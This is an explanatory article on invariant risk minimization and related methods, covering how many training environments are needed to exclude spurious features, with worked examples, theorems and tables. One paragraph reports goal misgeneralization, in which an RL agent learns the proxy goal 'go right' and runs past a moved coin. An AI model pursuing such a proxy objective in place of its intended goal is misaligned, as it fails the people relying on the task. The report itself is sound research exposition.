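# How many training environments invariance-based learning needs to exclude spurious features

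## What is invariance-based learning, and what does a training environment contribute?

Invariance-based learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train on data from several sources and keep only the features whose relation to the target (what the model has to predict) is the same in all of them. The usual example is telling cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a neural network can classify almost every training picture correctly from the landscape alone, but it then fails on a cow standing on a beach.

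*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents this as a thought experiment, but *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) had already shown a commercial image tagger's output on such photographs. The tagger's first label for a cow on an Alpine pasture was "cow", at 99% confidence, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included water, beach and seashore, and no animal. The paper also measured the effect under tighter control, using wildlife cameras at 20 fixed sites in the American Southwest. A classifier trained on pictures from ten of the sites mislabelled 19% of new animal pictures from those ten and 41% of pictures from nine others, although the region and the species were the same. Vision models have improved a lot since 2018, so the gap between the two error rates matters more here than the rates themselves.

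Each camera site is an *environment* (called a "domain" in many papers), which is a source of data with its own distribution. A hospital or one setting of a simulator can also be an environment. In the cow example, the environments could be two countries. Suppose 80% of the cow pictures from the first country show pasture, and 90% of those from the second. Green then predicts "cow" well in both countries, but not equally well, so the background is a *spurious feature*, one that predicts the target in training but whose relation to it changes between environments. The shape of the animal is an *invariant feature*, because a given shape predicts "cow" equally well in every environment.

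Definitions of invariance differ in strictness. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires the whole distribution of the target, given the invariant part of the input, to be the same across environments. Arjovsky and colleagues require only the average value of the target, given the features, to be the same. Others, including Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) in *ZIN*, use the term only for direct causes of the target. *ZIN* also notes that the field has no single definition.

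Ordinary training, or *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), pools the data from all training environments and minimizes the average error, so it uses any feature that lowers that average. *Domain generalization* is the harder task of learning from a few environments and predicting well in others that supplied no training data, labelled or unlabelled. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a diagnostic system that learns from a few hospitals' records and then has to work in many other hospitals. Success is usually measured by the error in the worst environment, seen or unseen.

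### A regression with three variables

Arjovsky and colleagues have an example small enough to work by hand. There are two inputs, X₁ and X₂, and a target Y:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²

Y = X₁ + new noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + new noise with variance 1

X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. All the noise is Gaussian with mean zero. The two training environments differ only in σ², which is 10 in one and 20 in the other. The task is to predict Y with a linear rule that minimizes squared error, using X₁, X₂ or both as inputs.

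With X₁ alone, the coefficient is the covariance of X₁ and Y divided by the variance of X₁, which is σ²/σ² = 1 for any σ². With X₂ alone, the covariance is 2σ² and the variance of X₂ is 2σ² + 1, so the coefficient is 2σ²/(2σ² + 1), which changes with σ². With both inputs, X₁ accounts for all of Y except Y's own noise. The difference X₂ − X₁ equals that noise plus an error of variance 1, and the best guess at the noise is k = σ²/(σ² + 1) times the difference. The prediction is therefore X₁ + k(X₂ − X₁) = (1 − k)X₁ + kX₂, whose coefficients also change with σ².

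| Inputs | Coefficients when σ² = 10 | Coefficients when σ² = 20 | Mean squared error (10; 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 10; 20 |
| X₂ | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.95; 0.98 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.91; 0.95 |

Only the regression on X₁ has the same coefficient in both environments, but its training error is more than ten times that of the other two. ERM on equal amounts of data from the two environments therefore puts a weight of 1/16 on X₁ and 15/16 on X₂. This rule is sensible as long as X₂ keeps following Y. In an environment where an intervention holds X₂ at one million, the ERM prediction is off by more than 900,000, while the error of the rule "predict X₁" is unchanged.

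X₂ counts as spurious here even though its correlation with Y is not due to chance. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) therefore use "environmental features" instead of "spurious" in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. For prediction, it matters whether the relation changes between environments, regardless of what produced it.

### The IRM objective

In the example, one can try every subset of the inputs and compare them. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) presents a method, invariant causal prediction, that searches for the causes of a target among measured variables in roughly this way. This doesn't work for photographs, because the inputs are pixels and no subset of pixels is "the shape of the cow", so the model has to learn the features themselves during training.

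*Invariant risk minimization* (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed for this purpose, splits the model in two. A *featurizer* Φ turns the input into features, and a final predictor w turns the features into a prediction. Write Rᵉ for the average error, or risk, in environment e. The objective is then:

minimize over Φ and w: Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ)

subject to: w minimizes Rᵉ(·∘Φ) in every training environment e

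The sum on the first line is the usual training error, which is lower when the features predict well. The second line is the invariance constraint, which allows a featurizer only if the same w is the best possible final predictor in each environment taken separately. In the example, a featurizer that passes X₂ along violates this constraint because the best coefficients differ between the two environments. Both lines are necessary because a featurizer that outputs nothing satisfies the constraint, by predicting zero everywhere, but is useless.

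Checking the constraint means solving a separate training problem for every environment each time Φ changes, which is too expensive for a neural network. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace it with a penalty, and they call the result IRMv1:

minimize over Φ: Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1‖² ]

Φ now outputs the prediction, and w is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. The gradient is the slope of an environment's risk as all predictions are scaled slightly up or down. If the slope is zero, a multiplier of 1 is already the best one for that environment. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty on a non-zero slope relative to training error.

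The ERM solution of the example has a slope of about +0.59 where σ² is 10 and −0.59 where σ² is 20, so slightly smaller predictions would reduce the error in the first environment and slightly larger ones would reduce it in the second. The two slopes sum to zero, as they must at a minimum of the pooled error, but the penalty adds their squares and is therefore positive. The rule "predict X₁" has slope zero in both environments and so has no penalty, but its training error is so much higher that λ has to exceed about 41 before its total is lower than the ERM solution's.

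Choosing λ is also hard on real data. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) inserted actors' names into film reviews so that one name was associated with positive reviews and another with negative ones. ERM's accuracy dropped by 18.6 points when the name suggested the wrong sentiment. With λ = 100, the drop was only 4.9 points (in part because effects in the two classes cancelled), but accuracy across all test conditions fell from 73.9% to 70.4%. With λ = 10, it rose slightly instead, to 74.5%, but most of the sensitivity to the name remained.

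IRMv1 is also a weaker test than the constraint it replaces. A zero slope rules out improvement by rescaling, but some other final predictor could still do better in one environment than in another. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, built an example with two binary inputs. On a test environment that reverses the spurious correlation, the loss is 0.18 for the full IRM objective, 0.28 for ERM, and 0.38 for the linear version behind IRMv1. In their setting, the linear version can fail even with infinitely many training environments. The number of environments needed therefore depends on the method.

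### Why one environment is not enough

With a single training environment, the IRM constraint does not rule out any choice of features. Whatever features Φ computes, some final predictor is the best one for them in that environment, and there is no second environment where a different predictor could be better. IRM therefore has the same solution as ERM.

In the regression example, the linear rules aX₁ + bX₂ whose slope is zero when σ² is 10 form an ellipse in the plane of a and b. All three regressions for that environment lie on this ellipse, so only training error distinguishes them, and it is lowest for the regression on both inputs. The environment with σ² = 20 gives a second ellipse, which meets the first at only two points: the rule that always predicts zero and the rule "predict X₁". The second environment therefore excludes every rule that uses X₂, and of the two rules left, "predict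 X₁" has the lower error.

A second environment can exclude spurious features only because it differs from the first. Two random halves of one dataset have the same distribution, so the second half adds no new constraint. Grunenwald and colleagues checked this case for text classifiers and found that IRM falls back to ERM when a shortcut has the same strength in both training environments. Zhou and colleagues show theoretically that, without distinguishable variation between environments, even unlimited data can leave the invariant part of the input undetermined. The common practice of shuffling data therefore works against invariance methods. The handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset came from many writers under different conditions, but its makers shuffled them so that the training and test sets would be alike, which erased the record of what is stable from writer to writer. Arjovsky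 and colleagues warn that splitting a dataset along an arbitrary variable is not a safe remedy, since the split can itself create spurious correlations or break the invariance one wants to find.

Lin and colleagues show what environment labels add by comparing two data-generating processes, each with two binary inputs and a binary target. In the first process, input A is invariant and agrees with the target 75% of the time in both environments, while input B agrees 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. In the second, B is invariant and agrees 85% of the time in both environments, while A agrees 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. When the environments are pooled in equal parts, both processes produce the same joint distribution, in which A agrees with the target 75% of the time and B 85%. An algorithm given only the pooled data therefore cannot tell which input is invariant.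 IRM, which uses the labels, picks the right input in each case. Lin and colleagues also prove that any pooled distribution of this kind fits another process with different invariant features.

They also ran the comparison on images. The first world was Colored MNIST, where the digits' colour is the spurious feature, and the second was a twin dataset where their shape is spurious. A method that infers the environments from pooled data had a test accuracy of 67% on the first and 18% on the second, while IRM, given the environment labels, had 66% and 85%. The method that infers environments has a built-in bias towards shape over colour, which is correct only for Colored MNIST.

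### Counting environments

One environment is too few and two can be enough, which raises the question of how the number grows with the problem. Chen and colleagues define a method's *environment complexity* as the number of environments it needs to find the right predictor, given unlimited data from each. The right predictor is the *optimal invariant predictor*, which Rosenfeld and colleagues define as the best predictor that uses all the invariant features and none of the spurious ones. Requiring all the invariant features excludes the empty featurizer. In the regression example, the optimal invariant predictor is "predict X₁".

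Theorists assume unlimited data, though it is unrealistic, to separate the problem of having too few samples from the problem of having too few environments. With few samples, a chance difference between two environments can look like a real one, or hide one. More samples fix this, but they don't make up for missing environments. A billion samples with σ² = 10 fix the coefficient of X₂ at 10/11 to many decimal places, but they don't show that it would be 20/21 in another environment. Assuming unlimited data also makes the resulting counts optimistic, because a method that fails with unlimited data from E environments has no better guarantee with a finite amount. Kamath and colleagues point out that IRM is very fragile when data are finite, since a predictor that is exactly invariant in the true distributions will generally not look invariant in samples from them.

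Most of the theory is stated in terms of E, the number of training environments, and d_s, the number of spurious dimensions, meaning the independent directions in which spurious features can vary. In the regression, E is 2 and d_s is 1. Chen and colleagues expect realistic problems to be much less favourable, with far more spurious dimensions than invariant ones and far fewer environments than dimensions of either kind.

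A trained agent can pick up the wrong goal much as a classifier can pick up the wrong feature. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end. "Go right" was a *proxy objective*, a goal that agrees with the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) compare such failures to shortcut learning in classifiers.

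## Why do linear methods need more environments than spurious dimensions?

The regression example had one spurious input, and two environments were enough to exclude it. With d_s spurious dimensions, a linear method generally needs more than d_s environments. To appear invariant, a spurious feature must satisfy one equation per environment, and d_s freely chosen weights can satisfy up to d_s such equations.

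### A first count, based on the number of inputs

Arjovsky and colleagues published the first count of the environments IRM needs, in Theorem 9 of their paper. They assume that the target is Y = Z₁·γ + ε, where Z₁ stands for the invariant features, γ for their weights and ε for noise independent of Z₁. The spurious features, Z₂, may correlate with the noise in any way. The learner receives only d inputs, each a linear mixture of Z₁ and Z₂.

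The featurizer Φ is a matrix of rank r, so it keeps r independent directions of the input and discards the other d − r. Suppose Φ satisfies the IRM constraint in more than

d − r + d/r

training environments, and that these environments differ enough from each other. The theorem then guarantees that the same final predictor is optimal in every possible environment.

The first part of the count, d − r, comes from the gradients of the training error. For a linear rule with the wrong weights, the error in each environment has a gradient, which is the direction of weight change that raises the error fastest. If the final predictor is already optimal in that environment, the gradient must lie entirely within the d − r directions that Φ discards, since otherwise adjusting the final predictor would lower the error. If the gradients from different environments span more than d − r dimensions, they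 cannot all lie within those directions, so the wrong rule fails the constraint in at least one environment. Arjovsky and colleagues describe this as each environment removing one degree of freedom from the set of invariant solutions.

The second part, d/r, guards against coincidences. A rule has d weights, and some choice of them might still make the gradients fit. Each environment beyond the first d − r imposes r equations on the weights, so it takes more than d/r additional environments to leave no solution.

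"Differ enough" means that, for every wrong rule, the gradients span more than d − r dimensions, a condition the paper calls linear general position. Arjovsky and colleagues also prove that, with enough environments, this condition holds with probability one if the environments' covariance matrices are drawn at random from a continuous distribution.

The count falls as the featurizer's rank rises. With 20 inputs, it is 39 for a featurizer that keeps one direction and 12 for one that keeps ten. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. For the regression example, with two inputs and a featurizer of rank one, the formula requires more than three environments, although two are enough. In a larger simulation with ten invariant and ten spurious inputs, IRM recovered the weights more accurately than ERM and invariant causal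 prediction, using only three environments. In both cases, the environments differ in the strength of a noise term, and changing that strength changes how all the spurious inputs relate to the target at once. The theorem does not assume this structure, so it must also cover environments that are much less informative.

Rosenfeld and colleagues have more basic objections. The IRM objective does not fix the rank of Φ, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the solution IRM selects. The theorem's environment count also grows with the number of raw inputs, even if only a few features determine them. If nine features determine an image of 784 pixels, a useful linear featurizer has a rank of at most nine, and the formula gives 862 environments at rank nine. Finally, the theorem gives only an upper bound on the number of environments needed, so it does not show that IRM fails with fewer.

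### A model that separates the two kinds of features

To get a bound in both directions, Rosenfeld and colleagues analyse a classification problem in which every quantity has an explicit formula. The label y is +1 with probability η and −1 otherwise. It could stand for cow and camel. Given the label, the features are Gaussian:

invariant features: z_c has mean y·μ_c and variance σ_c² in each dimension

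spurious features: z_s has mean y·μ_e and variance σ_e² in each dimension

The subscript e marks what changes between environments. The vector μ_e has d_s entries, one for each spurious dimension. If the first dimension is the greenness of the background, a positive first entry means that cows in this environment stand on greener ground than camels on average, and a negative one means the reverse. The invariant mean μ_c and variance σ_c² are the same in every environment. The learner has unlimited data from each environment but observes only a mixture x = f(z_c, z_s), from which the features can in principle be recovered. In the linear case, f and the featurizer are both linear.

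The result depends on a short calculation. Consider a single feature t that has mean +m for one class, −m for the other, and variance v. With equally common classes, the log-odds of the first class are the logarithm of the ratio of the two bell curves:

[(t + m)² − (t − m)²] / 2v = (2m/v)·t

The best coefficient for the feature is therefore 2m/v, which depends only on the ratio of the mean to the variance. If a feature's mean and variance change in proportion, its best coefficient is the same in every environment, and IRM treats it as invariant.

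For this model, Theorem 5.1 of Rosenfeld and colleagues has two halves:

- If E > d_s, then under conditions on the means and variances, every linear featurizer that satisfies the IRM constraint with a non-zero final predictor ignores the spurious features completely.
- If E ≤ d_s and the vectors μ_e are linearly independent, there is a linear featurizer that uses spurious features, satisfies the constraint, and has lower training error than the optimal invariant predictor.

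In the second case, IRM therefore relies on spurious features even if the optimization works perfectly.

### How a spurious feature passes the test

The proof of the second half constructs the offending feature. Choose a direction p of length one in the space of spurious features, and use the single number p·z_s as a feature. In environment e, its mean is ±p·μ_e and its variance is σ_e², so its best coefficient is 2(p·μ_e)/σ_e². For this to be the same in every environment, p has to satisfy

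p·μ_e = σ_e²·μ̃ for every training environment e

where μ̃ is a constant. These are E linear equations for the d_s entries of p. Because the means are linearly independent and E is at most d_s, a solution exists for μ̃ = 1, and rescaling p to length one then fixes the value of μ̃. If there are several solutions, the construction takes the one with the largest μ̃, which predicts the label best.

The best coefficient of this feature is 2μ̃ in every training environment. If the featurizer outputs the invariant features together with p·z_s, one final predictor is therefore optimal in all these environments. This predictor has lower training error than the optimal invariant predictor because it uses an additional informative feature. In a new environment, however, p·μ_e need not have the same relation to σ_e², so the coefficient can be far off or even have the wrong sign.

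Rosenfeld and colleagues also calculate that the featurizer can retain d_s + 1 − E spurious dimensions in this way. With one environment, this number is d_s, so nothing is excluded. Each further environment lowers it by one, and with E = d_s a single direction is left. When E is below d_s, the damage comes only from p, because the other retained dimensions are unrelated to the label in all training environments and the final predictor gives them a weight of zero.

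### An example with two spurious dimensions

Suppose there are two spurious features, z₁ and z₂, and all variances are 1. In the first environment their mean vector is (1, 0), so only z₁ is related to the label. In the second it is (0, 1), so only z₂ is related to the label. Neither feature is invariant by itself, but the direction p = (1, 1)/√2 has the same dot product, 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, with both mean vectors. The feature (z₁ + z₂)/√2 therefore has the same distribution, given the label, in both environments.

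If we add one invariant feature with mean 0.5 and variance 1 and make the two classes equally common, the best rule that uses everything the IRM constraint allows predicts +1 whenever z_c + z₁ + z₂ is positive. The following accuracies come from the normal distribution.

| Rule based on | Training, mean (1, 0) | Training, mean (0, 1) | New, mean (1, −1) | New, mean (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
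| z_c | 69% | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| z₁ + z₂ | 76% | 76% | 50% | 8% |
| z_c + z₁ + z₂ | 81% | 81% | 61% | 19% |

The last row is the IRM solution. ERM on equal amounts of data from the two environments gives the same rule, so the invariance constraint made no difference.

Now suppose the training data also includes the environment with mean (1, −1). Weights b₁ and b₂ on the spurious features pass only if their products with the three mean vectors are equal, so b₁ = b₂ = b₁ − b₂. The only solution is b₁ = b₂ = 0, so IRM returns the rule based on z_c.

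When the variances are equal, a spurious direction passes the invariance test if all the mean vectors lie on one hyperplane perpendicular to it (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). Two points in a plane always lie on a common line, and three points in space always lie on a common plane. In general, d_s points in d_s dimensions always lie on a common hyperplane, so excluding every spurious direction takes at least d_s + 1 environments. The additional environment helps only if its mean is off the hyperplane that the others share, which is usually the case. A third environment with mean (0.5, 0.5), for example, would lie on the line through the first two and exclude nothing.

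### When there are more environments than spurious dimensions

The first half of the theorem has to cover every linear featurizer, including those that blend invariant and spurious features into one number. Rosenfeld and colleagues write the output of the featurizer as Az_c + Bz_s, with matrices A and B, so that the aim is to show B = 0. If one set of coefficients β is optimal in every environment, the formula for the best coefficients implies that the vector

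2Bμ_e − σ_e²·BBᵀβ

is the same in all of them.

With equal variances, the second term is constant, so Bμ_e must be constant too. B therefore maps the difference between any two mean vectors to zero. If d_s + 1 mean vectors do not all lie in one hyperplane, their differences span the whole spurious space, so B must be zero. The final predictor can then use only invariant features, and it remains optimal in any environment possible under the model.

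When variances differ between environments, having more environments than spurious dimensions (E > d_s) may not be enough. A blend of invariant and spurious features can satisfy the IRM constraint even though its mean changes, as long as its variance changes in proportion, so the variance acts like one more spurious dimension. For example, suppose d_s = 1 and there are two environments. The invariant feature has mean 0.75 and variance 1 in both. The spurious feature has mean 1 and variance 1 in the first environment, and mean 2 and variance 3 in the second. The blend z_c + z_s/2 then has mean and variance 1.25 in the first environment and 1.75 in the second. Its best coefficient is 2 in both, so it satisfies the constraint. With balanced classes, the blend's accuracy is 87% in the first environment and 91% in the second, against 77% for the invariant feature, so IRM selects the blend. A third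 environment excludes this blend unless the spurious feature's variance there equals twice its mean minus one.

The theorem excludes this counterexample by requiring a certain ratio of variances and weights to differ between environments. When E is exactly d_s + 1, that ratio is always the same, so the condition cannot hold. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that the optimal invariant predictor is the best IRM solution if and only if E > d_s. That threshold is correct when the variances are equal, but it can be one environment too low when they are not. With unequal variances, d_s + 2 environments are enough unless the points given by each environment's means and variance all lie on one hyperplane. The number needed still grows by one with each added spurious dimension.

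The bound improves on the count from Theorem 9. With three invariant dimensions, six spurious dimensions and nine inputs, the ideal featurizer has rank three, and the older formula requires more than nine environments. The newer result requires seven, or eight if the variances are unequal. It also doesn't depend on the number of raw inputs, so a 784-pixel image generated from the same nine features would need no more environments than a table with nine columns, if the pixels were linear mixtures of the features.

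### How much a purely spurious predictor can gain

A spurious feature with a tiny advantage in training would be enough to make the optimal invariant predictor lose, and that would not be very worrying. The IRM solution could still be close to the intended one. Theorem 5.3 of Rosenfeld and colleagues rules out this reassurance. If E ≤ d_s and the mean vectors are linearly independent, there is a predictor that uses *only* spurious features, satisfies the IRM constraint, and has a lower error rate than the optimal invariant predictor in every environment where two conditions hold:

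σ_e·μ̃ > ‖μ_c‖/σ_c

2·σ_e·μ̃·‖μ_c‖/σ_c ≥ |log(η/(1 − η))|

The left side of the first condition is the mean of the feature p·z_s divided by its standard deviation, and the right side is the same ratio for the invariant features combined, so the condition requires the spurious direction to be the stronger signal. In the two-dimensional example, the first condition is 0.71 > 0.5, which is why z₁ + z₂ alone has an accuracy of 76% in training while z_c has 69%. The second condition excludes problems where one class is so common that the features hardly matter. With balanced classes, its right side is zero and it holds automatically.

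It is hard to calculate in general how often the first condition holds, because μ̃ depends on how all the mean vectors are arranged, so Rosenfeld and colleagues simulated it. They drew a common mean vector at random, added larger random deviations for each environment, and solved for μ̃, with 20 runs per setting. For a variance of 1, the strength of the spurious direction was close to √(d_s − E). They compared this with √d_c, roughly the strength expected from d_c invariant dimensions with randomly drawn means. On these figures, the spurious predictor outperforms the invariant one until E reaches about d_s − d_c, or about 90 environments for 100 spurious and ten invariant dimensions. The exact number depends on how the simulation scales the two kinds of signal. The pattern arises because, when there are many more spurious dimensions than environments, the equations for p have many solutions,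 and the best of them can combine weak signals from many dimensions into a strong one.

### A simulated check, and other penalties

Rosenfeld and colleagues also trained predictors with the IRM objective on data from their linear model, with three invariant and six spurious dimensions. They set the parameters so that the invariant features allowed 71.9% accuracy, while the spurious features allowed 99.8% on data like the training data. They tested the predictors on new environments from the same source, and again on those environments with the spurious means reversed. They did this in five runs with different environments.

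With up to six environments, IRM generally performed about the same as ERM, very well on ordinary new environments and very poorly on reversed ones. With more than six, its accuracy on the reversed environments rose sharply towards that of the optimal invariant predictor. The theory predicts this threshold for d_s = 6. In some runs, IRM found the invariant solution with exactly six environments. The paper's conjecture is that the misleading solution is then a single point instead of a subspace, so the optimizer can miss it.

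The experiment checks the mathematics on data that match its assumptions, so it doesn't show how many spurious dimensions real data have. Having enough environments was also not sufficient in practice, because training often collapsed to the ERM solution unless the penalty weight λ and the learning rate had suitable values. The experimenters had to search for a setting that worked in all five runs.

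Changing the penalty does not remove the problem. One alternative to IRM, risk extrapolation (REx), penalizes the variance of the training error between environments, on the assumption that a predictor that relies on spurious features will do better in some environments than in others. But when the environments have equal variances, the feature p·z_s has the same distribution given the label in every training environment. A predictor that adds this feature to the invariant ones therefore has the same error in each training environment, and its penalty is zero. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that this predictor achieves a better REx objective than the optimal invariant predictor for every penalty weight. In the two-dimensional example, the rule z_c + z₁ + z₂ is wrong 19% of the time in both training environments, so comparing error rates would not reveal that it relies on spurious features.

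For unequal variances, they choose p so that p·μ_e is proportional to the standard deviation σ_e instead of the variance. The resulting purely spurious predictor again has the same error rate in every training environment. It beats the optimal invariant predictor if its signal is strong enough to meet a condition similar to that of Theorem 5.3. They also extend the linear results to a further penalty, which is always zero when the stricter IRM constraint holds, so any spurious solution that satisfies IRM also has zero penalty.

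### Which assumptions the lower bound needs

The scope of the lower bound depends mainly on the variances. If they are the same in all environments, the bound applies to every method, not only to IRM and related methods. In the two-dimensional example, (z₁ + z₂)/√2 behaves in both training environments exactly as an invariant feature would. A learner that sees only mixtures of the features cannot distinguish it from z_c without data from the missing environment, however it processes the data it has.

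If the variances differ, the data contain more information, and the lower bound applies only to methods that don't use it. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) keeps the same data model but replaces the IRM objective with direct calculations. One of its algorithms compares the covariances of the features and needs only two environments if the variances differ. Another uses only averages and needs d_s + 1 environments whether or not the variances are equal.

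The algorithm based on averages computes the average input for one class in each environment. The invariant part of this average is the same everywhere, so the averages differ only in the spurious directions. E environments give E − 1 independent differences, so covering all d_s spurious directions takes at least d_s + 1 environments. The algorithm then discards those directions and trains an ordinary classifier on what is left. Unlike IRM, it avoids a difficult optimization problem, so with unlimited data, the number of environments is the only obstacle in this model.

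The number of environments needed also depends on the number of classes and on how their means relate. In the Gaussian model, the means of the two classes are mirror images, so the second class repeats the information from the first. Rosenfeld and colleagues chose this arrangement to simplify the calculations and write that their proofs do not depend on it, but it makes a large difference for the method of averages. Wang and colleagues show that if the means of k classes vary separately, each class contributes its own differences, and d_s/k + 1 environments are enough, with d_s/k rounded up. Six spurious dimensions then require seven environments with mirrored classes, four with two separate classes, and two with six separate classes. This reduction requires that the environments affect the classes in different ways. If a new camera darkens all pictures by the same amount, it reveals only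 one spurious direction, however many classes there are.

Another assumption is that the spurious features can shift in all d_s directions, and that future environments may shift them in any combination. Zhou and colleagues get the same number in a related model, where the environments change how the spurious features respond to a numerical target. Their condition for recovering the invariant features is that the differences between environments cover every spurious direction, which takes at least d_s + 1 environments. They present this condition as sufficient, and note that fewer environments can be enough if the spurious variation is lower-dimensional or has some other structure. The lower bound of Rosenfeld and colleagues requires linearly independent means, which is the least structured case and also the typical one if the means are drawn at random from a continuous distribution in d_s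 dimensions.

The guarantee for large E depends on linearity, because it relies on each environment removing a degree of freedom, and Rosenfeld and colleagues find that this reasoning fails for nonlinear featurizers. The linear theory also leaves out some simple problems. Kamath and colleagues give an example with two binary inputs in which the linear version of IRM can fail even with infinitely many environments. Theorem 9 does not apply to this example because the noise flips the sign of an input at random, rather than being an independent term added to a linear relation.

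In slides for a talk on their paper, Rosenfeld and colleagues wrote that having more environments than spurious dimensions seems unachievable in practice, and that a linear count is probably unavoidable without stronger assumptions. They thought that with the right assumptions, a number proportional to √d_s or even log d_s might be feasible. Two of them also co-wrote the later paper by Chen and colleagues, which shows that, in a variant of the Gaussian model, an algorithm that matches feature distributions across environments succeeds with high probability after a number of environments proportional to log d_s. In the same variant, ERM and IRM still cannot generalize unless the number of environments grows at least in proportion to d_s.

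## Does the number of environments matter, or how much they differ?

An environment adds a constraint only if it differs from the others. A requirement such as E > d_s is based on each environment adding one new constraint, so each theorem that gives a required number of environments also states how they have to differ.

Arjovsky and colleagues' linear general position condition applies to the error gradients, while Rosenfeld and colleagues' conditions apply to the mean vectors of the spurious features. For IRM to succeed, no mean vector may be an affine combination of the others (a weighted sum whose weights add up to one), which rules out three means on one line. Rosenfeld and colleagues' proof that IRM fails with d_s environments or fewer assumes that the means are linearly independent, so that no mean is a weighted sum of the others, whatever the weights.

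Two environments with spurious-feature means (1, 0) and (2, 0) and equal variances show why the failure proof needs linear independence. IRM finds the right answer here, even though two environments are too few for two spurious features by the count. A weight b₁ on z₁ passes the invariance test only if b₁ = 2b₁, so b₁ = 0. The feature z₂ is unrelated to the label in both environments, so IRM gains nothing by using it. IRM succeeds because the environments differ along the only spurious direction that predicts the label in training.

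Randomly drawn environments almost always meet these conditions. But the conditions require only that a difference exists, and it may be too small for a learner to detect with finite data.

### A nearly duplicate environment

In the earlier example with means (1, 0) and (0, 1) and variance 1, the combination (z₁ + z₂)/√2 has a mean of 0.707 in both environments. A third environment with mean (1, −1) shows that the combination is not invariant, because its mean there is 0.

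Now suppose the third environment instead has mean (1, 0.05), almost the same as the first. The three means are not on one line, so with unlimited data no spurious feature passes. But the combination's mean in the new environment is 0.742, only 0.035 from its mean in the other two. With n labelled examples from each environment, the estimated difference between two environments has a standard error of √(2/n), or 0.045 for n = 1,000. At that sample size, even a truly invariant feature would typically differ by more than 0.035 by chance. The difference reaches two standard errors with 6,400 examples from each environment, but if the third mean is (1, −1), 16 are enough.

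Even unlimited data would not entirely solve the problem for IRMv1. When environments differ only slightly, its penalty grows roughly with the square of the difference, so a nearly duplicate environment adds almost no penalty unless λ is very large.

Finite-sample theorems therefore require the environments to differ by a minimum amount. In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) form a matrix from the gradients of all environments, multiply it by its transpose, and require the smallest eigenvalue of the product to exceed a fixed value. The number of samples IRM needs to get within a distance √ε of the right linear rule then grows as 1/ε². *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) likewise requires a margin between invariant and non-invariant sets of variables, and an estimation error small enough to detect that margin.

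When environments differ widely, a little data can be enough to exclude spurious features. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) includes simulated examples with two features and 200 samples per environment. Two environments leave two candidate sets of invariant features, and adding a third, informative environment leaves only the correct set.

### Measuring diversity

Zhou and colleagues make the size of the differences part of the theory. In their main model, the target is a linear function of k invariant features plus noise, and the spurious features are

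X_s = μ_e·Y + noise

where the vector μ_e changes between environments. The *separation parameter* γ measures how much it changes. In this model, γ is the largest difference between two environments in any single entry of μ_e.

A large γ can leave a spurious direction unexposed in two ways. It is a maximum over the features, so one feature that varies a lot is enough to make it large, even if all the others stay the same. It also looks at the features one at a time and can miss a combination that stays constant while its parts vary, such as z₁ + z₂ above. Zhou and colleagues therefore add the *environment-difference matrix*, summed over all pairs of environments:

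F = Σ (μ_e − μ_e′)(μ_e − μ_e′)ᵀ

For a direction p of length one, pᵀFp is the sum of the squared differences between environments along p. The smallest eigenvalue of F is this sum for the least exposed direction. The example gives these values:

| Training means | γ | Smallest eigenvalue of F |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0.05) | 1 | 0.002 |
| (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, −1) | 2 | 0.39 |

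With two environments, γ is 1 although one direction is completely hidden. The near-duplicate leaves γ unchanged and barely raises the eigenvalue.

Zhou and colleagues define an invariance gap to test whether the data identify the invariant features. For any candidate set of k directions, they compare the distribution of the target given those directions between each pair of environments, and the gap is the largest divergence they find. The data identify the invariant features if every other candidate set has a gap greater than zero. In the model above, this holds whenever F has full rank, except when terms cancel exactly, which has probability zero.

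Which factors the environments change can matter as much as how strongly they change them. Under certain assumptions about the interventions, *Beyond identifiability* (2026) shows that about log d environments can identify d hidden causal factors if each environment intervenes on several factors at once. A logarithm is plausible because each environment either changes a given factor or leaves it alone, so three environments allow eight different patterns.

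### What is doubling γ worth?

Once the environments are diverse enough, Zhou and colleagues find that the best achievable squared error in locating the invariant directions is proportional to

k·d_s/(n·E)

where n is the number of samples per environment. This is a minimax rate, meaning the best any method can guarantee in the worst case. The numerator is the number of free parameters in the choice of k directions out of k + d_s. The denominator is the total number of samples, so it makes no difference to this rate whether they come from 20 environments or 40. The result assumes, rather than derives, that the invariance gap grows quadratically as one moves away from the right answer.

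A second theorem makes the role of γ explicit. Recovery becomes possible at around

n* = C·k·d_s/(E·γ²)

samples per environment. Well below n*, every method has a large error in the worst case, and well above it the error falls in proportion to 1/(n·E·γ²). The constant C depends on noise levels and has no stated value, so only the ratios in the following table are meaningful. It uses C = 1, k = 4 and d_s = 16.

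| E | γ | Samples per environment | Samples in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 320 | 6,400 |
| 40 | 0.1 | 160 | 6,400 |
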